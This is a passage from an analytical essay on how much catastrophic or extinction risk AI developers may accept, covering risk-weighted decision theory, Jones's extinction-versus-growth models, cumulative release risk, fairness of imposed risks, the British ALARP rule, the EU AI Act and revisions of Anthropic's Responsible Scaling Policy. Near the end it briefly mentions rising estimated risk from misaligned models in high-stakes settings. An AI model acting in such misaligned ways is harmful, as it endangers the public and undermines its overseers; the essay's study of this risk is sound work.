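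Buchak replies that this depends on what Rhoda can choose. If she can't bind her future self, then taking the gift and keeping the plain version was never an option. Her present and future selves are like two people who each do their best and reach a result that both would have liked to avoid. This is unfortunate but not irrational. If she can make a plan and stick to it, she will accept the survey and end up better off.

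The reply defends Rhoda's rationality, but in practice a developer that follows her rule and can't commit itself in advance might refuse free information about its own system. Companies can often commit themselves, for example by having the board set the release conditions before testing starts, so they may be better placed than individuals to follow Buchak's theory.

### How much risk of extinction wealth can justify

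The loss of 30 in the release example is an assumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to work out how bad extinction is, compared with the benefits of AI, from the value people already place on their lives. He begins with a simple model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, and society decides how many years to use it.

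Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on estimates that put a 40-year-old's remaining life at around $10 million. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk, which is an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, they will give up more consumption for another year of life. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

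How soon this happens depends on the *curvature of utility*, which is how quickly additional consumption loses its value to people. Jones measures it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, no matter how much people consume.

With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, the acceptable chance of extinction is only 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain, so society should stop at once in all three cases.

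In a second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction on the day it adopts AI. Without AI, it would grow by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
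| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The threshold is only 7.1% because infinite wealth adds so little to well-being in this model. With γ at 2, well-being today is 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Infinite consumption would add 1 and extinction would remove 6, so the usual formula, B/(B + L), gives a threshold of 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would provide half that gain anyway, which lowers the threshold to 7.1%.

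With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does, because a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of dying and its benefit is not subject to the limit on what consumption can add. With γ at 1.01, that limit is so high that infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk more. Bostrom's tolerance of high risks also comes from longer lives, and it remains even when he assumes diminishing returns to them.

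Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

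Jones doesn't propose any of these figures as a limit, and he describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as made up. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. Like Bostrom's simple model, his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who considers extinction worse should accept less risk than the table allows. The models also leave out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk.

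Jones's slides for an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), list a new paper titled "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?" The figures in his earlier paper already suggest a large sum. If a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption.

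### Taking the same risk again

A risk-averse developer who refuses one release might still accept a thousand like it. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people should consider each choice as part of a longer series of decisions, and that all but the most risk-averse would then prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. For example, Rhoda rejects a single release with a 2.5% failure probability, but she would value a series of a thousand independent releases of that kind at roughly +140. The series has a total expected value of +225 and about a 93% chance of an overall gain.

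The long-run argument assumes that developers can carry on after a failure. If every failure meant extinction, the chance of surviving all thousand releases would be about one in 100 billion. The argument is therefore a good reason to ignore risk aversion only when losses are recoverable.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the name *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept that much risk because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save people from them. Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show, before deployment, that the risk is small.

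Aaronson's 2% covers the continued development of AI as a whole. Häggström warns against using such a figure as the limit for each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe after n releases is

1 − 0.98^n,

which is 18% after 10 releases, about even after 35, and 87% after 100.

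The risks may not be independent. If all the models rely on the same training method, which either works or doesn't, then 35 releases might be hardly more dangerous than one. If no two releases would fail in the same circumstances, the total risk is 70%. A run of harmless releases might suggest that the shared method works, but it is weaker evidence about later, more capable models.

To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 independent and equally risky releases, each one could carry a risk of at most 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. If the releases never stop, any fixed limit would let the total risk approach 100%, so the limit has to shrink over time. For example, if the first release may carry a risk of 1%, the second 0.5%, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2%.

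The total also has to include the risk from every developer. Five developers that each keep their own total at 2% could together create a risk of almost 10%. A limit on each release therefore needs a limit on the total across all developers, and each developer has to know how much of that limit the others have used before it adds more risk.

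## Risks imposed on people who did not agree to them

Even if developers kept their combined risk within an agreed limit, most of it could fall on people who gain little from AI and had no part in the decision. An expected-value calculation gives the same result whether the risk falls on them or on people who chose it and benefit from it.

### One release, two thresholds

In the earlier release example, success brings a gain of 1 and failure a loss of 30. Suppose the developer receives half of the gain and bears 1% of the loss, and the rest goes to other people. The developer then stands to gain 0.5 or lose 0.3, so its threshold probability of failure is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. The threshold is still 3.2% for everyone together, and about 1.7% for everyone except the developer.

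| Failure probability | Value to the developer | Value to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.49 | +0.20 | +0.69 |
| 3% | +0.48 | −0.41 | +0.07 |
| 5% | +0.46 | −1.01 | −0.55 |
| 50% | +0.10 | −14.60 | −14.50 |

A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will release the system even if it correctly estimates a 50% chance of failure.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. A developer that decides about a risk and benefits from it but bears hardly any of the loss seems an obvious candidate.

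### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson has long criticised the practice of weighing total risks against total benefits. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Standard risk analysis finds the factory acceptable because its economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total harm to health, even though the neighbours bear all of the harm and receive only a small share of the benefits.

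In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. The only available repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in, while letting the gas out would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in has the better expected value, with 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. This example is less convincing than the factory, since sparing the repairman would lead to about nine more deaths on average. But most people would want to know whether he had volunteered, which makes no difference to the calculation.

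*Weighing Risks and Benefits* (Hansson, 2004) contrasts this collectivist way of weighing risks with an individualist one from clinical medicine, in which the benefits to each person must outweigh the risks to that person. Hansson thinks different fields adopted different methods mostly out of habit. An AI diagnostic tool in a clinical trial might therefore have to meet the stricter individualist standard, while a general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people has to meet only the collectivist one.

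Hansson doesn't want to apply the individualist standard to each risk separately, because that would stop all car traffic. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive across town. But if she is allowed to drive too, she and the stranger impose similar risks on each other, and both may be better off. People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while the neighbours of a distant factory bear the risk of making products she does use.

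Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and allows an exception when the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. He includes "equitable" because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside that society.

In the release example, sharing the gains could turn an unfair risk into a fair exchange. At a 3% failure probability, the developer could pass on benefits worth 0.44 to the people at risk, leaving both sides with an expected gain of about 0.03. At 5%, no such payment could leave both sides better off, because the total expected value is negative. A fair exchange therefore requires both a positive total expected value and a developer that shares the gains.

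It is harder to see how the exchange could be reciprocal. Drivers impose roughly similar risks on each other, but a few AI companies can impose a risk on billions of people who can't impose a comparable one in return. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and doesn't specify what share of the benefits would be fair.

### Whether each person could accept the risk

*Contractualism*, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right only if one could justify it to each person. On this view, small benefits to many people can't outweigh a grave harm to one, so a contractualist would save one woman's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. But almost any common activity will eventually kill someone, so the theory seems to forbid driving and flying unless it makes some allowance for risk.

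Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, makes that allowance by considering each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A person's complaint against a policy is the harm it might do her, reduced in proportion to how unlikely that harm is. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

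- The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- The third saves all but 1,000 children, whom doctors can already identify.

Frick compares three vaccines for a million children. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third is certain to fail 1,000 particular children, who will die, and to keep the rest in full health. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. Frick chooses it over the first, although about 1,000 children will die, because it is the best option for every child before anyone knows who will die. He rejects the third because nobody could justify it to the 1,000 children it is certain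 not to help. An expected-value calculation would treat the second and third vaccines as equally good.

By this test, a risky release is acceptable if it improves every person's own prospects. Bostrom assumes in his life-expectancy model that launching superintelligence could do this for people now alive. If some people can only lose, the test requires comparing the strongest complaint on each side. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Their complaint is much weaker than the one travellers would have if flying were banned, so Frick's approach permits air travel.

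If ten million people live under the flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, about ten of them will be injured. Endörfer objects that Frick's approach can't explain why those ten deserve full compensation. If fair compensation for losing an arm is $1 million, a farmer's claim discounted by the chance of injury would be worth $1. Endörfer argues that contractualists can avoid this result by considering the undiscounted complaints of the people who will foreseeably be injured.

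Rüger objects that Frick gives too much importance to ignorance. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the person in the weakest box or disfigure the other 25, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, so no one knows who is in the weakest one, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.6 if the villain kills one person and about 9.5 if he disfigures the rest, so Frick has to allow the killing. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change whom we save.

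*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* responds to this sort of problem by reducing the weight of complaints only for objective risk, not for people's lack of information. This proposal would matter for AI, where a 5% failure probability may reflect ignorance about whether a finished system contains a defect. It also matters whether a developer could find out who would be harmed. If a medical AI system is dangerous only for patients with a rare gene, the developer shouldn't be able to justify the risk to those patients by avoiding a cheap test that would identify them. Frick can agree, because he excuses such ignorance only when there are justifiable limits on the cost of removing it.

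### Asking the people at risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump his car across a drawbridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first. Häggström, writing shortly before the release of GPT-5, points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

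In medicine, patients must give informed consent, and any patient can refuse. Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't suit large engineering projects. If everyone affected had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. But if a project went ahead and exposed some people to risks they had refused, Hansson would not call that informed consent.

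Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw none of this, though he cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race towards superintelligence.

Democratic consent protects individuals less than a veto would. A majority can vote to impose a risk on a minority, just as a factory's distant customers could outvote its neighbours. Voters in one country also can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere. The worldwide majority that Häggström demanded in his reply to Bostrom would meet this second objection, but no existing institution is set up to hold a global vote.

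### Harm from withholding a system

Withholding a useful system can also expose people to harm they didn't choose. If a system could find a treatment for a fatal disease, patients could die during a delay they never agreed to. If every option required consent from everyone it might harm, neither releasing nor withholding the system would be permissible.

One answer is that Hansson's right protects people from risks that others create, and a developer that withholds a system doesn't create the disease. This supports a stricter standard for releasing a system than for withholding one, but it doesn't settle every case. For example, a regulator could hardly justify blocking a well-tested vaccine on the grounds that he didn't create the virus.

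Frick's approach lets us compare the complaints on both sides. Suppose an AI system would eliminate a patient's 10% chance of dying this year, but releasing it would add a one-in-100,000 chance of death for everyone. The patient would have a much stronger complaint against withholding the system than anyone would have against releasing it. But if release added a 6% chance of death for everyone, it would lower the patient's risk by only about 4 percentage points and raise a healthy person's by 6, so the healthy person would have the stronger complaint.

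A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by offering the system only to people who accept its risks. That works for a treatment whose side effects are limited to the patient, but not for a model that could help someone attack strangers.

### Interests that distort the estimate

A developer with much to gain may also underestimate the failure probability. Suppose it sincerely wants to use the 3.2% threshold for everyone together. If the evidence supports a 5% estimate but wishful thinking halves it to 2.5%, the developer will release the system believing its expected value is +0.23, when it is really −0.55.

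This can happen without anyone lying, for example if people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. The safety test described earlier caught 80% of the systems that would fail, and a pass lowered the failure probability from 5% to about 1.2%. Suppose the team assumes that any warning is a mistake and repeats the test until the system passes, up to five runs in total. If the runs are independent, a system that will fail has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A pass then lowers the failure probability only to about 3.4%, which is above the threshold. A team that reported only the last run would still claim 1.2%.

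Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%, so underestimating the risk can't be the whole explanation for risky releases. Häggström suggests that AI companies continue partly because they expect someone else to build the technology anyway, think humanity is better off if they get there first, or feel sure they can solve the safety problems in time. Market pressure also plays a part. He admits that speculating about other people's motives is difficult and may be unfair.

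Outside review can correct a biased estimate. Reviewers who gain nothing from a release have less reason to want a low figure, and they can ask how often the team ran the test. But a developer whose own risk threshold is 62.5% will still go ahead when the risk is accurately estimated at 5%, unless the reviewers can block the release.

Liability for harm changes the developer's threshold. If the developer received half of the gain and had to bear half of the loss, its threshold would be 0.5/(0.5 + 15), or 3.2%, the same as the threshold for everyone together. If it had to bear the whole loss but still received only half of the gain, its threshold would fall to 1.6%, and it would hold back some systems that are worth releasing.

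Liability also gives the developer a reason to want an accurate estimate. But a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue it after extinction. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying 3 units, its threshold would be 0.5/3.5, or about 14%, however much larger the damage might be.

### When any developer can act alone

Even developers who want only what is best for everyone can release too many dangerous systems if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value contains a random error, and anyone who thinks the value is positive goes ahead, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin introduced a few rabbits to Australia, which many other people could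 have done but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one releases is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a system in error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. If all the developers relied on the same tests and always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. Self-interest makes the problem worse. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one of five independent developers releases the system would be 67%.

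Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial release, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will block it. This supports Häggström's concession about vetoes.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information, following existing laws and institutions, or taking a vote. If five developers each had a 10% chance of error and decided by majority vote, a harmful release would go ahead only if at least three were wrong, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening. A developer can also correct for the problem on its own. If it finds that nobody else favours a release, it should suspect that it has overestimated the benefits.

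Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied their peers have often brought about progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most others with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action by pointing to this historical record. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent thinking. The record is also a poor guide to releases that could cause extinction, because no society could have survived such a failure and learned from it.

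A vote among developers would reduce random errors but not the effect of interests they share. If each developer expected to receive half of the gain from its own release and bear 1% of the loss, all five might vote to allow releases with a 5% chance of failure. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone an action would affect. They also point out that a vote among those able to act can exclude people who never acquired the means because they thought the project was harmful. An industry vote on AI would exclude anyone who decided against starting an AI company because the technology seemed too dangerous.

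## How developers and regulators accept residual risk

Developers who voted on one another's releases would still need a rule for how much residual risk to accept. Regulators and companies already use several such rules, which rely on expected value to very different degrees. Some compare the cost of each safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Others set a limit that no benefit can override. Still others let the developer go ahead if it publishes its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risk.

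### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that safety engineers shorten to ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about a miner who died when part of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safeguard only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

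In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three regions. It treats risks above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. It suggests a limit of a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of death for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about one in a million, it usually asks for no further action. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, provided the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

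Even in this middle region, the rule differs from maximising expected value. If a safeguard costs C and prevents an expected harm H, an employer who maximises expected value adds it when C is less than H. The British rule requires the employer to add it unless C is greater than kH, where k is greater than 1. The regulator has not fixed k, but expects it to grow with the risk.

Suppose a factory uses a machine-learning model to inspect X-ray images of welds in gas pipes. The factory makes 100,000 welds a year, of which 1,000 are defective, and the model misses 2% of the defects, so 20 bad welds go into service. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths. A human inspector could recheck the images for which the model's confidence is lowest and catch half of the missed defects, preventing an expected 0.01 deaths a year. If the factory values preventing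 a death at £2 million, the recheck is worth £20,000 a year. It would fail an expected-value test if it cost £50,000 a year. But if k is 3, the factory has to pay for it, because the cost is less than three times the benefit, or £60,000.

Because of the upper limit, it also matters how many people share the risk. If the 0.02 deaths are spread evenly over 1,000 people near the pipes, each faces a yearly risk of one in 50,000, and the factory may weigh costs. If the whole risk falls on ten maintenance workers, each faces a yearly risk of one in 500. That is above the limit for workers, so the factory has to reduce the risk or stop.

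Engineers can almost always improve a model a little by collecting more images, so they need to know when to stop. If spending another £100,000 a year on data would catch one more defect a year, it would prevent 0.001 deaths, worth £2,000, and the factory could refuse to spend the money under any plausible k. The rule can also favour deployment. If human inspectors miss 5% of defects, replacing them with the model prevents 0.03 deaths a year, and a factory that kept the inspectors as a precaution might be breaking the rule. These conclusions depend on the model missing only 2% of defects. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers need the model to catch every defect in a sample of about 150 defective welds.

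The rule can stop a release that has positive expected value. With a gain of 1, a loss of 30 and a 3% failure probability, the expected value of release is 0.07. Suppose a further safeguard costs 0.8 and cuts the failure probability to 2%. It prevents only 0.3 units of expected harm, so a developer who maximises expected value leaves it out. With k at 3, the developer has to add it, and release is then worth 0.38 − 0.8 = −0.42, which makes withholding the system the better choice.

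British regulators are stricter still about accidents that kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a one in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If a developer had a 5% chance per year of causing such an accident, its risk would be 250 times that limit.

### The European test of acceptability

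Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. A provider therefore can't approve five separate 1% risks one at a time and ignore the total. It must first remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls for those it can't remove, and finally inform and train users. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

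These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the European Commission's earlier draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", as unworkable. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and allowed providers to weigh costs and benefits. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, because they saw acceptability as a value judgment that needs public legitimacy.

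The final wording answers only part of this criticism. A safeguard that costs €10 million and prevents €1,000 of harm may be technically feasible, so a provider who took that phrase literally would have to install it. Elsewhere in Article 9, lawmakers refer to "an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements, which gives providers some room to refuse. But European providers have to work out what to balance, whereas British employers know that they must weigh cost against harm, with a bias towards safety.

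The most capable general-purpose models fall under other parts of the Act, and the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how their providers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and allow a margin for error. They go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is closer to a fixed limit than to expected value, because a profitable model must meet the same criteria as an unprofitable one. But each company sets its own criteria, and a company that gains from a release has an interest in lenient ones.

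### Anthropic's move away from a fixed limit

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had taken measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause, regardless of the benefits of going ahead.

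In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed exceptions to the limit. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

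By early 2026, Anthropic was also struggling to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. On February 10, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling out that ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In biology, too, the evidence was unclear. According to Anthropic (2026), its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

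Version 3 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise. Besides the ambiguous tests, Anthropic cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

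Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, still commits the company to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a similarly strong argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly that AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or had plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Outside these two cases, the policy states no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

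Most of the revisions between February and July changed procedures or definitions. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. In May, it revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In July, it changed the threshold for automated research so that it does not count as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down and overall progress stays constant. Anthropic's stated reason was that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration.

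### What a Risk Report has to justify

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company has to analyse the residual risk, which it calls "remaining absolute risk" and defines as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It also gives an overall assessment and explains whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". An expected-value calculation would answer the same question, but the policy doesn't require one or specify whose benefits count.

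Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The company promises to acknowledge when a model is "posing significant risks in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must also compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it.

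These requirements are useful because they prevent a small marginal risk from hiding a large total risk, but they don't specify how large the total may become.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, weighs the company's overall risks against the benefits of its "operating as a frontier AI company". It groups those benefits under beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical for others, and informing the world about AI. The overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination together take up less than a page. This comparison makes sense for deciding whether Anthropic should exist, but it can't show that a particular model was worth releasing, because most of the benefits might remain if Anthropic held that model back for six months. Crediting every release with all of the company's benefits would also count the same benefits more than once.

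### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, thinks the old promise gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant pausing for perhaps years, staff had a reason to argue that it hadn't. He also thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy pushed the company to build filters that are hard to get around, which needed help from many busy teams. But he saw no realistic way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years without halting or nearly halting development.

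Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. He expects that in the current political climate it would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals, whereas a leading developer is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situations, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. He generally aims for the most risk reduction per unit of harm to the business. This resembles the middle region of the British rule, where people compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, but his approach lacks that rule's upper limit.

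Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own requirements. It can pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and be tempted to understate the extra risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option. They also welcome the reports' coverage of models that the company uses only internally, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

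Williams and Freund worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they don't expect a report that admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead to do the same. Other companies may also copy the weaker promise without the extra openness. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

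Both sides have a point about honesty. A promise that the company would probably have abandoned under pressure was misleading, and people who relied on it have reason to be angry. But admitting to a risk doesn't reduce it, just as Clifford's shipowner would not have made his ship safer by admitting his doubts about it.

### When each developer adds only a little risk

The argument from marginal risk can be tested on two developers with similar systems. Each developer gains 1 from releasing its own system if there is no failure, and each loses 30 if there is a failure, whoever caused it. The probability of failure is 0 if neither releases, 6% if one does and 7% if both do. The table shows the expected value of each choice to a developer.

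| | The other holds back | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.86 | 0.93 − 2.10 = −1.17 |
| Hold back | 0 | −1.80 |

If the other developer releases, releasing is better by 0.63, because the first developer faces most of the danger either way and releasing at least brings the gain. If the other holds back, holding back is better by 0.86. Each should therefore release if it is sure the other will, but both are better off if neither does.

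When both release, each can truthfully report that it added only one percentage point to the risk. The reported additions total two points, but the actual risk is seven. Neither developer accounts for the other five, because each treats its rival's release as fixed. Whether a rival's risk is "unavoidable", as Anthropic assumes in its definition, depends partly on what the rival expects Anthropic to do.

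A developer who trusts the other to wait has no reason to release. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead even if the other holds back. If q is the probability that the other developer will release, releasing has an expected value of −0.86 − 0.31q and holding back has −1.80q. Releasing is better only when q is above about 58%, so each developer needs only enough assurance that the other will wait to keep q below that level.

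Anthropic's conditional promises therefore make some sense, but the condition is strict. The company promises to match its rivals' precautions only if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In this example, a developer who thought there was a 30% chance that the other would release should hold back, because holding back has an expected value of −0.54 and releasing has one of about −0.95. Anthropic's policy would allow it to hold back in such a case but wouldn't require it to.

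The example favours cooperation because both developers bear the loss in full. Suppose one of them bears only 1% of it, as a company with the private incentives discussed earlier might. Releasing alone is then worth about +0.92 to that company, so it will release whatever the other does. The other developer can only choose between −1.17 and −1.80. Karnofsky thinks the real situation is more like this, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a unilateral promise to pause does little good. But a developer who wants to release has a motive to assume the worst about its rivals, and in the original example, raising q from 50% to 60% reverses the decision.

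If a regulator charged each developer a modest penalty of 0.7 for releasing, two developers who bore their losses in full would both hold back, and neither would pay the penalty. Holding back would be better whatever the other did, since −1.87 for releasing is worse than −1.80 for holding back. The developer who bears only 1% of the loss would still release unless the penalty were more than about 0.93.

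### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has so far justified going ahead mainly by claiming that its risks are small. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a powerful model from spring 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. However, it was not slowing development in general, and an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company.

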